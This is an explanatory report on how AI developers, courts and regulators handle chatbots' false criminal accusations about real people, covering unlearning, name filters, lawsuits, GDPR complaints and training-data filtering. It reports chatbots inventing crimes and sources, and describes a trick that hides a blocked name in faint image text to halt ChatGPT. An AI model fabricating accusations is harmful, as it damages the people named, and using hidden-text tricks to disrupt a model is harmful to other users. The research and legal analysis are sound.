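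Much of this research counts wrong answers as success because the aim is to hide a fact. If King wanted a chatbot to forget his first novel, naming Hemingway's instead would still hide the right answer. But someone falsely accused of a crime has no such fact to hide, and a different false accusation could harm her just as much. Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, and one of their five tests was whether a model avoided inventing facts about the person it had forgotten.

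### Matching the request to what the model knows

Quellmarsh can tell a developer which claims appeared in her client's chat or in the newspapers, but she cannot see which of them the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a request doesn't match the model's knowledge.

They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups but not the third. One deletion request covered only the first group, and another covered the first and third. The table shows the average probability the model gave the correct answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

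| Facts tested | Before | Request covering learned facts only | Request that also covered unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, and in the request | 99.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Learned about the same people, but not in the request | 99.6% | 62.4% | 38.2% |
| Learned about other invented authors | 99.5% | 65.8% | 41.2% |

With the narrower request, facts about the same people that the request left out faded hardly more than facts about everyone else. The forgetting had not spread to other facts about the person, and the remaining decline was general damage. This helps someone like Turley, who wants to keep his biography. But if a model had also learned the claims about Quellmarsh's prison sentence and the robbed charity, a request to forget the conviction could leave them in place.

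The broader request barely improved the intended forgetting but did much more damage elsewhere. Kim and colleagues explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

change in the loss on other facts ≈ η × ⟨g(forget), g(other)⟩

Here η is the step size, and each g is the direction to move the weights to raise the loss on that set of facts. The brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two directions agree. The direction for facts the model had learned was fairly specific and overlapped little with other knowledge, but the direction for facts it had never learned overlapped broadly with everything else, because there was nothing specific to remove. A lawyer who asked a developer to delete every conceivable accusation as a precaution could therefore make the model worse without protecting the client.

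Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. Their procedure prompts the model for everything it can say about a person, splits the replies into single facts, and asks follow-up questions about each. It then puts the resulting questions to the model several times and discards those with inconsistent answers. This improved the balance between forgetting and damage in most of their comparisons, but more than half of the forget set still concerned things the model had never learned.

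The consistency check could help in Quellmarsh's case by showing whether there is a stable claim to remove. If the model's answers vary between embezzlement, forgery and a gardening prize, it is guessing, and there is no such claim. If the answer is embezzlement every time, the claim is stable, but consistency alone doesn't show whether the coverage or her profession made it so. The procedure keeps a stable answer in the forget set even when it is false, because the model would otherwise keep repeating it to users.

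### What later training restores

Developers often keep training a model after they release it, and their customers may finetune it on their own data. Either could bring back what unlearning removed. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers rapidly recovered the knowledge when finetuned on the forgotten data again. Models unlearned with the paper's own method resisted this better, but not as well as a model that had never seen the data. Any model can learn a claim from new documents, but the rapid recovery suggests that some trace of the earlier training remained.

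Text can restore forgotten facts without repeating them. *BLUR* (2025) tested recovery with texts that varied in how closely they related to the forgotten subject. For the famous people in RWKU, these ranged from passages about films and celebrities, to facts about popular car brands, to meaningless filler. It concluded that more closely related texts restored more.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute this. They point out that the sets of text in that comparison differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery at any point, text on related subjects lost most of its advantage. In a test on Harry Potter, the filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

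They then directly compared the effects of subject and sentence form. A Llama 2 model had to forget ten authors in the TOFU dataset and was tested on whether it could give an author's full name from a date and place of birth. One set of later training texts contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other set contained requests for full names in the usual wording, but for different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while training on the second quickly restored them.

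The first set even included those names with the birthplaces, but in the opposite order, so the direction of the question may have mattered as well as its wording. Yoon and colleagues say the effect arose because unlearning had suppressed the repeated phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Later training on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it.

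If this carries over to news, reports about other people could lead a model to accuse Quellmarsh again. Courts convict accountants of embezzlement fairly often, and journalists describe these cases in similar words. A model that had only learned not to complete "the accountant was convicted of" could relearn the phrase from those reports and then apply it to her. The experiment used small sets of nearly identical questions, though, and ordinary news is much more varied.

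The researchers also found a promising remedy: paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model lost the names and not just the phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names did not return, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. A developer could similarly rewrite the accusation as a headline, a question, a line from a profile and an entry in a list of offenders.

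Fresh coverage would be a harder test than any of these harmless texts, because it would repeat the accusation. A complaint to a regulator, a lawsuit, or an announcement that the company had made its model forget the claim could each produce new articles. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model first forgets ten famous people using 801 passages about them, then trains on a random half of those passages and has to fill in missing facts. A version for Quellmarsh would use articles written after the unlearning, some with the denial and some without it.

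Until someone runs that test, the quick recovery from old texts suggests that new ones would restore at least the link between her name and the crime. The model might also relearn the denials in the articles, which would leave it roughly where it was before the unlearning. A developer who keeps updating the model with recent news would have to retest its answers about Quellmarsh after each update.

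## Blocking a name, and the legal routes to correction

A company can also leave the weights alone and filter the model's output. The model may still produce the accusation, but other software blocks it before the user sees it. The company can add such a filter within days and apply it to next year's model as well, which it can't do with an edit to the weights.

### Stopping any reply that contains the name

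ChatGPT's answers about Jonathan Turley changed more than once. Two days after his column appeared, Oremus found that the chatbot no longer named him in reply to the original prompt. Palacios-González, in *ChatGPT Has a Sexual Harassment Problem*, describes asking about the case soon after the story broke and getting the sensible answer that there had been no reports of sexual harassment against the professor up to September 2021. 404 Media reported that by late 2024, typing "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt, even halfway through a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat.

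Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that halts the model's output before the user receives it. Users had found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer had the same effect. The filter seems to check replies as well as prompts. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered the error, although that prompt doesn't contain the name.

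ChatGPT falsely said that Hood, the Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. He learned of the claim from members of the public, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The bribery scandal was real and involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but Hood was the whistleblower. Accurate reports of the scandal had therefore linked his name to the crime long before ChatGPT existed, much as Martin Bernklau's court reports had linked Bernklau's name to the crimes he covered.

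Accounts of how Hood's dispute ended differ. Ars Technica reports that it was over in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had allowed. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that he gave up the lawsuit largely because it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. UTS (2024), a note from the University of Technology Sydney, still reported the end of the case as news in February 2024. Both accounts may be right, if the filter solved his immediate problem and he kept the option of suing for some months afterwards. Either way, he got a block and no court ruled on his claim.

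The reasons for the other blocks are less certain. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had neither complained nor threatened to sue. Techdirt dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. OpenAI has publicly explained only the David Mayer block, which it attributed to an error in one of its tools and removed. ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, although he had sued OpenAI in 2023.

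### What a block costs

A filter that matches letters can't tell one David Mayer from another. Ars Technica points out that hundreds or thousands of people may share the name, and that a teacher with a David Mayer in class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The filter also gave strangers a way to interfere with other people's chats. Riley Goodside, who tested Grok's surname the following year, put "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could also put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

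Blocking a name suppresses accurate information about the person as well as the false accusation. Users could no longer learn from ChatGPT that the story about Turley was false, or what he had written on constitutional law. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that the block had lasted more than a year, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) tried his name repeatedly in April 2025 and still got only "I'm unable to produce a response."

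The protection was also incomplete. According to Ars Technica, the filter did not affect OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on the same models. Those products could still have repeated the accusation, as could a rival's chatbot. The block itself led to new coverage of the false claim. When journalists discovered the list of blocked names in late 2024, their articles explained why each person might be on it, and Ars Technica's article described the invented harassment scandal again, a year and a half after the first reports.

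Ida Quellmarsh would be a relatively good candidate for a block, because her name is rare and a chatbot has little else to tell people about her. A client who got an error message would learn nothing about her record, true or false. But the client might wonder why her name causes an error and ask a different chatbot.

### Refusing a topic, or leaving out a source

A name block protects only people the company has already heard about. Palacios-González asked ChatGPT which British philosophers had been accused of sexual harassment, then varied the profession and the country. ChatGPT listed people who had been accused alongside people who had not, and supported the false entries with invented dismissals, an invented public letter and dead links. A colleague who worded the question differently got other names, none of whom had been publicly accused. Several of the people listed had published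 on sexual ethics, which may be why the model named them.

He concluded that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from answering such questions. People who want to know about real cases can search for reliable sources. Such a refusal would have kept Quellmarsh off a list of dishonest accountants even when no one yet knew she was at risk.

One reader of the post replied that the category has no natural boundary. People also ask about murder, racism, embezzlement and scientific misconduct, sometimes because they are choosing a business partner. A chatbot that refuses all such questions leaves them unable to check, and the reader expected this to be hardest on those with the least time and skill to search elsewhere. That objection is stronger now that so many people use chatbots as search engines. It is weaker if the chatbot refuses only requests for lists of offenders, which seem especially likely to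 produce fabricated answers, and still uses retrieved pages to answer questions about a named person.

The company behind a search-connected chatbot could also keep certain pages out of the model's input. xAI did something like this when it told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. If Microsoft had excluded Turley's column, Bing could not have drawn the accusation from it, but it would also have lost his denial. Excluding pages also would not prevent errors that the model introduces itself. In a case decided in Munich in 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had tied two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. According to the summary quoted in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026), the court found that the software had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared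 in none of the linked sources.

### A lawsuit that OpenAI won

Someone who can't persuade a company to act can sue for defamation. In the United States, the claimant generally must show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement to someone else and was at fault in doing so. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

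*Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first lawsuit over a chatbot's false claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and it answered that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, so its conclusions are findings rather than assumptions made for the sake of argument.

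Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* gives three separate reasons why OpenAI won. First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read its warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's place would have done, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The court refused to hold that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

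Quellmarsh's claim would be stronger on at least two of these points. Her client had no particular reason to doubt the chatbot, and Quellmarsh lost money if the client hired somebody else. But news coverage could weaken later claims of the same kind. Under the court's reasoning, readers who know that the chatbot invents things are less likely to take its answer as fact, and some readers learn this from coverage of chatbot errors. Some people who ask about her after reading the newspaper story will only want to see whether the chatbot still gets it wrong.

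### Robby Starbuck and 22 statements

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At this stage she had to take Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, and she wrote that she intended "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". The ruling is therefore good evidence of what Starbuck alleges, but not that his allegations are true.

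He alleges that in 2023 Google's Bard chatbot linked him to a well-known white supremacist. That December he complained on X, addressing Google's accounts and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over came after both letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He says all 22 are false, including accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

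If the allegations are accurate, the false statements continued after the company received notice of them. But the accusations kept changing, which looks more like the model repeatedly making up crimes for one man than repeating a crime it had memorised. Blocking his name would have stopped all of the accusations, whereas editing the model or using unlearning to remove one would probably have missed the next.

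The ruling does not mention any answer that cited coverage of earlier errors as a source for its accusations, and Starbuck alleges that Google's software invented its sources. However, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that about six months before suing Google, he had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Four of the 22 statements, all from August 2025, make the same claim. Google's models could have picked it up from reports of the Meta case, through search or through training. They could equally have generated it independently, as Meta's model did, because Starbuck is a conservative activist. Answers from Google's models before the Meta lawsuit would help to decide between these explanations, but the ruling contains none on this subject.

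The other 18 statements have no similar history. The white supremacist claim that Starbuck publicised in 2023 isn't among the 22, though it should have been one of the most likely to return if publicity were the main cause.

Some of the evidence Adams allowed is weak. The figure of 2,843,917 people who supposedly received false statements about Starbuck came from Google's chatbot, as did an "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) calls such admissions red herrings, because a chatbot's statements are not evidence of how the company built it. It takes more seriously the allegation that Google kept publishing false statements about Starbuck after being notified. PPC Land quotes Google's public reply that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something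 misleading. Adams declined to assume that this had happened here and left it for the parties to establish with evidence.

She distinguished *Walters* on similar grounds. The Georgia court had evidence of the warnings the user saw, but the Delaware court did not yet have evidence of Google's warnings to users. Walters also had no proof that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google beforehand.

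### James Keene and seventeen months of AI Overviews

James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the statements he attributes to AI Overviews, none of which has yet been proved.

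| Date | What the AI Overview allegedly stated about Keene |
|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | He was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia"; later, that the sentence was for murdering three women |
| 15 June 2026 | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
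| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". He says the claim about a life sentence was back, or still there, more than a year later. In the September statements, he disputes the guns and the word "kingpin", and the murders don't appear. Google may have corrected the worst claim, or the summaries may vary from one search to the next. Running the same searches every week would have shown which.

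The only source these statements reportedly cite is Wikipedia, and Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. There is no sign that an AI Overview cited news of his lawsuit. The specific prison town suggests the software confused him with another person in his story, though that is a guess. Like Starbuck's case, this is evidence that a false claim can persist, but not that news coverage made it persist.

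Both men's complaints to Google also matter legally. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, advises claimants that a case based on a single fabrication is hard to win, and that a case is stronger if errors recur after the company has been warned. It also recommends keeping records of lost business and of people who believed the false claim.

The Munich court ordered Google to stop making the false statements about the two publishers, reasoning that an AI Overview is Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages. The summaries appeared when users accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" to the company's name (UTS, 2026). The order is preliminary and concerns companies, but it is closer to what Quellmarsh wants than damages years later.

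### Accuracy and erasure in European law

European data protection law lets a person seek correction without showing that readers believed the claim. Under Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that processes personal data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The law was written with records in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a model that stores no entry for a person.

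The main test is the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap it gave between the two sons was close to the real one. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. By then, OpenAI had replied to Holmen with what noyb calls a template.

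noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and finetune its model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to impose a fine. It acknowledged that ChatGPT had since gained web search and might be less likely to repeat the story, though the original conversation was still stored. The organisation's lawyer told TechCrunch that a small disclaimer about mistakes is not enough, which is nearly the opposite of the Georgia court's view. No regulator has decided who is right. According to noyb's page on the case, the Irish Data Protection Commission took the lead in June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in November 2026. An earlier complaint, listed in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, had also gone from Austria to Ireland and was unresolved after a year and seven months.

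A smaller dispute that did close shows more clearly what erasure can mean in practice. In 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) sets out OpenAI's answer. OpenAI said its training data is not indexed by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would not find everything about someone that way. It did not find the complainant's email address in the data, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had objected to an earlier answer but did not reply to the regulator's final letter, so the regulator treated the matter as settled.

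Such a promise would do little for Quellmarsh, because news stories about her would contain her name but not her email address. Filtering by name would remove those stories, but also the directory entry and any article reporting that she had been cleared. It would also leave the existing model unchanged, and her trouble began with a guess that didn't depend on any article. A right to have inaccurate data corrected fits her problem better than a right to erasure, but the previous two sections showed how hard it is to correct one claim in a model's weights. A regulator might accept a name block as a reasonable step, which would satisfy someone who wants to be left alone but do little for someone who wants the model to give an accurate answer.

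### Complaining in public

Every public remedy adds text that links the name to the accusation. noyb's complaint blacks out Holmen's address but prints his full name and ChatGPT's answer word for word. Before the complaint appeared, he had never been a public figure. A chatbot that searches for him now will mostly find pages about the false murder accusation.

Court documents may be more likely than news stories to entrench false claims in later models, because a judge deciding whether a case may continue has to stay neutral, while a reporter can write that an accusation is false. The Delaware ruling lists the 22 statements by number, and nearly every one has Starbuck's name and an alleged offence in the same sentence. His denial comes after the list. Volokh's prompt showed how a chatbot can use a page like that when someone asks for examples of offenders.

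Silence can also harm the accused person, who can't see who else has received the same answer. One commenter on Palacios-González's post imagines someone choosing among 200 applicants. Even knowing that chatbots make things up, that person may reject the applicant whom the chatbot accuses, because 199 others are available. The applicant never learns why, and so can't deny the accusation. Turley (2023) wrote that someone who finds out late is left with "no clear avenue or author in seeking redress".

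Publicity also appears to work faster than private complaints. OpenAI changed its answers about Turley within two days of his column, though he hadn't asked it to. Google contacted Starbuck on the day he posted. Keene complained privately and got an apology but, he says, no lasting correction. Holmen got a template reply. These are only a few cases, and private complaints that worked would leave no public record. Starbuck's public complaints didn't solve his problem for long either.

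Whether to speak out depends partly on how much harm a denied accusation does. Suppose 100 prospective clients ask chatbots about Quellmarsh. Without coverage, the chatbots tell 20 of them that she is an embezzler. With coverage, they tell 5 that she is an embezzler and 60 that a chatbot once falsely accused her. Coverage prevents 15 accusations but adds 60 denials, so she is better off only if a denial puts off a client less than a quarter as often as an accusation does. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

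A confidential complaint to a regulator avoids some of this. The Irish record of the Dutch case omits the complainant's name, so it gives later models nothing to connect with a person. Quellmarsh could also write to the company privately, keep copies, and go to court or to the newspaper only if the accusation came back. But a private correction reaches only one company. Other developers' chatbots would have no published denial to find, and any of them could generate the same false accusation.

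## Keeping reports out of the training data, or keeping them in

Developers can also filter the training data before a model learns the accusation. If no document in the data connects Ida Quellmarsh with embezzlement, a new model can't learn the connection from the coverage. But most documents that mention the accusation also contain her denial, so deleting them removes the denial too.

### Finding and sorting the documents

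No developer seems to have published a filter for false claims about named people, but one could combine steps from filters for other subjects.

The first step is a plain text search for every document that contains "Quellmarsh" and a word from a short list, such as "embezzle", "fraud" or "theft". O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started in a similar way in *Deep Ignorance*, when they filtered out text about biology related to weapons. Their program looked for 6,178 technical terms and let a document through if it contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed this step, which left far fewer for a slower check.

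Next, a small language model classifies each match by how it treats the accusation. An article may assert that she embezzled money, report that a chatbot said so without adding whether it is true, or deny it. Telling these apart is harder than recognising text about biology, because all three kinds of article use nearly the same words. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored high enough. That rule would wrongly flag a court ruling that lists the accusations on one page and gives the denial several pages later.

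The developer then deletes, rewrites or keeps each kind of document, or hides part of it from the model. Before training starts, people should read a sample of what the filter removed and what it kept, to estimate how often it was wrong.

### How many reports slip through

In this hypothetical example, 250 of the 300 articles about Quellmarsh contain the denial and 50 are reposts that omit it. Another 100 documents match the search only because they mention a cousin with the same surname who prosecutes fraud cases. The error rates that follow are invented.

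The search finds 90% of the 300 articles and misses those that misspell her name or show the headline only as a picture. It also finds all 100 documents about the cousin. The classifier correctly flags 80% of the reposts it reads, but it also wrongly flags 8% of the articles with a denial and 5% of the documents about the cousin. So

reposts that survive = 50 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 14

articles with a denial that the filter removes = 250 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 18

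documents about the cousin that it removes = 100 × 0.05 = 5

A developer could also skip the classifier and delete every match.

| | Before filtering | After deleting flagged documents | After deleting every match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with the denial | 250 | 232 | 25 |
| Reposts without it | 50 | 14 | 5 |
| Documents about the cousin | 100 | 95 | 0 |

The classifier removes 36 reposts but also 23 legitimate articles, and the share of the coverage that lacks a denial falls from 17% to 6%. Deleting every match leaves only 30 articles about the accusation, but 17% of those still lack the denial, and the training data no longer includes anything about the cousin's career.

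Real errors would be less evenly spread, because a classifier that mislabels one repost will probably mislabel every copy of it. A single mistake could let through dozens of documents or remove an agency report that many newspapers printed.

### Hiding or rewriting a passage

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. In their first version, the model still reads a hidden token, but training doesn't teach the model to produce it. Training lowers

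sum of −mᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for hidden tokens and 1 for all others. If a developer hid the last word of "A chatbot falsely called Ida Quellmarsh an embezzler", this sentence would never make "embezzler" more likely after her name. The second version also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford tested both on medicine, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced words with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, replacing words also did less damage to knowledge of biology than deleting documents did. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A model might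 similarly learn an accusation from a quotation in an otherwise harmless article.

Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of words, and adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective. Hiding more text compensated for a poor classifier but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They also warn that very large models might learn from the few samples that get past a filter, which in the example above would be the 14 reposts.

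Hiding only the crime keeps the rest of a news article, including the word "falsely", but the model might then learn that a chatbot made a false claim about Quellmarsh without learning what the claim was. If a client asked, the model might guess, and because Quellmarsh is an accountant, it could easily guess embezzlement.

A developer could instead have a model rewrite each report so that it opens with her clean record. Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest this could backfire, although they used rewriting for a different purpose. They had a model rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors and added the results to the training data, hoping their filtered models would know even less about biology. The rewritten papers brought no clear benefit, and the models often did better on the biology tests afterwards. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models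 familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Similarly, a rewritten report could get every fact about Quellmarsh right and still mention her name alongside the crime.

### The best evidence that filtering works

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered text and some without. Their strongest filter removed every document with two or more of the listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on biology questions with four possible answers, after discarding questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

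| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown in the question | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology, options scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model showed no measurable knowledge of the subject on the second test, where guessing would give a score of 25%. Even the most thorough version of the filter, which used a classifier at both stages of training, added less than 1% to the computation required.

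The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those protections but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. For Quellmarsh, this is an advantage over unlearning, where harmless later training sometimes brought the forgotten facts back.

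*DETER* (2026) gives a much less impressive figure. It trained its largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, on text without medical content. After finetuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered text. The 300 articles about Quellmarsh amount to 150,000 tokens. But the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about what they say, so *DETER* does not show that the filtered model had caught up on facts. Still, a developer who filters the pretraining data and then updates the model with recent news would have to filter the news too.

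### Why one name is a different problem

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up without any precise knowledge. The statement that Quellmarsh robbed a charity is precise, so on this view filtering should work for it. But the statement began as a model's guess, and filtering would not remove the general tendency to guess.

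Missed documents also matter more when a filter is meant to remove a single claim. In a test on a mixture of papers and web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. The remaining 2% could hardly teach a model a whole field of biology, but one repost can contain the entire accusation. Still, a handful of reposts would probably have no effect on a model of moderate size.

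Removing the wrong documents could also do more harm in the Quellmarsh case. Only 44% of the documents that the word list caught in that test were about the target subject. A model can make up for lost biology papers with others, but Quellmarsh has only 40 directory pages, and a careless search could remove those along with the coverage.

The closest test on individual subjects is the experiment that removed sentences about places from Persian text. The model could still learn about those places in other languages, so removing sentences about an obscure person might have a larger effect.

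Filtering could also make it easier to teach a model to decline. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the placeholder model could easily distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. If that works for names, a developer who hid "Quellmarsh" throughout the training data might find it easier to train the model to say it doesn't know her. That training would address the original guess, which filtering alone does not.

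### The argument for keeping corrections

Raza and colleagues argue against removing falsehoods. They argue that a model trained on filtered data doesn't learn to reject the false claims that were removed. They propose that false claims, each with a label and a correction, make up 5 to 10% of the finetuning text, and they compare this to a vaccine. Developers would store the claims separately from ordinary data, cover many subjects and languages, and add "boosters" as new falsehoods appear.

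Their experiments covered only part of this proposal. They tested new claims and new subjects, and they varied the dose in one model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

| Share of labelled false claims | New false claims rejected | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

This supports a dose of 5 to 10% for that model and that set of claims, although the researchers seem to have measured the dose in examples, not tokens. They didn't compare the method with filtering or train on the same claims without labels, so we can't tell from their experiments whether labelled falsehoods are better than none or whether the labels caused the result. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. But accuracy on a separate test of truthful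 answers rose by 12 points on average, which makes blanket rejection an unlikely explanation. Raza and colleagues list excessive refusal as a risk and call their argument mainly conceptual.

Corrections are also worth keeping because a model trained without any of the coverage may still invent the accusation. Removing corrections therefore makes most sense for a model that reliably declines to answer questions about people it knows nothing about. If a model usually guesses, a correction may be the only thing in its training data that could stop it from guessing.

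A developer could try to combine the two approaches by removing the coverage from pretraining and adding one verified correction to the finetuning data. Because the finetuning set is much smaller, the correction would have far more weight there than any news story would have in pretraining. But Kang and Choi found that models had trouble learning, through finetuning, facts whose terms had rarely appeared together in pretraining, and removing the coverage would make Quellmarsh's name and "embezzlement" two such terms.

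The reposts without a denial are the easiest to decide on. They contain the accusation and nothing that would help a model reject it, so a developer loses little by removing them. Keeping them with a warning at the top would probably help little, since such notices barely reduced belief in plausible claims in the experiments on disclaimers.

### Refusing the crawler

Publishers can also try to keep their reports out of training data. The simplest way is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, though compliance is voluntary. Few websites use it to refuse AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five central European countries and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% did so.

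News sites refuse AI crawlers much more often, but the reliable ones do so most. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that an independent rating organisation considered reliable with sites that it said often published falsehoods. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the others. More than half of the reliable sites refused OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with fewer than 5% of the others.

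Suppose that half of the sites with careful reports about Quellmarsh block GPTBot, as do 5% of the sites with reposts that omit the denial. About 125 articles with the denial and 48 reposts remain, so the share without a denial rises from 17% to 28%. The calculation assumes that reposts without a denial appear on unreliable sites, and that assumption will often be wrong. But where it holds, newspapers that protect their own work could increase the share of coverage without a denial, even as the total amount of coverage falls.

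A newspaper that refuses only one AI crawler, such as GPTBot, could still supply its articles to any developer who downloads Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the main source of web text for training. In Lawenda's survey, among sites that refused AI crawlers by name, the share that also refused Common Crawl's crawler ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

The hosting company often decides whether a small site refuses AI training. Lawenda found that 60 to 95% of a platform's sites refused it when that was the default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch the setting on. A default that a blogger has never looked at may therefore determine whether their repost about Quellmarsh enters the next collection.

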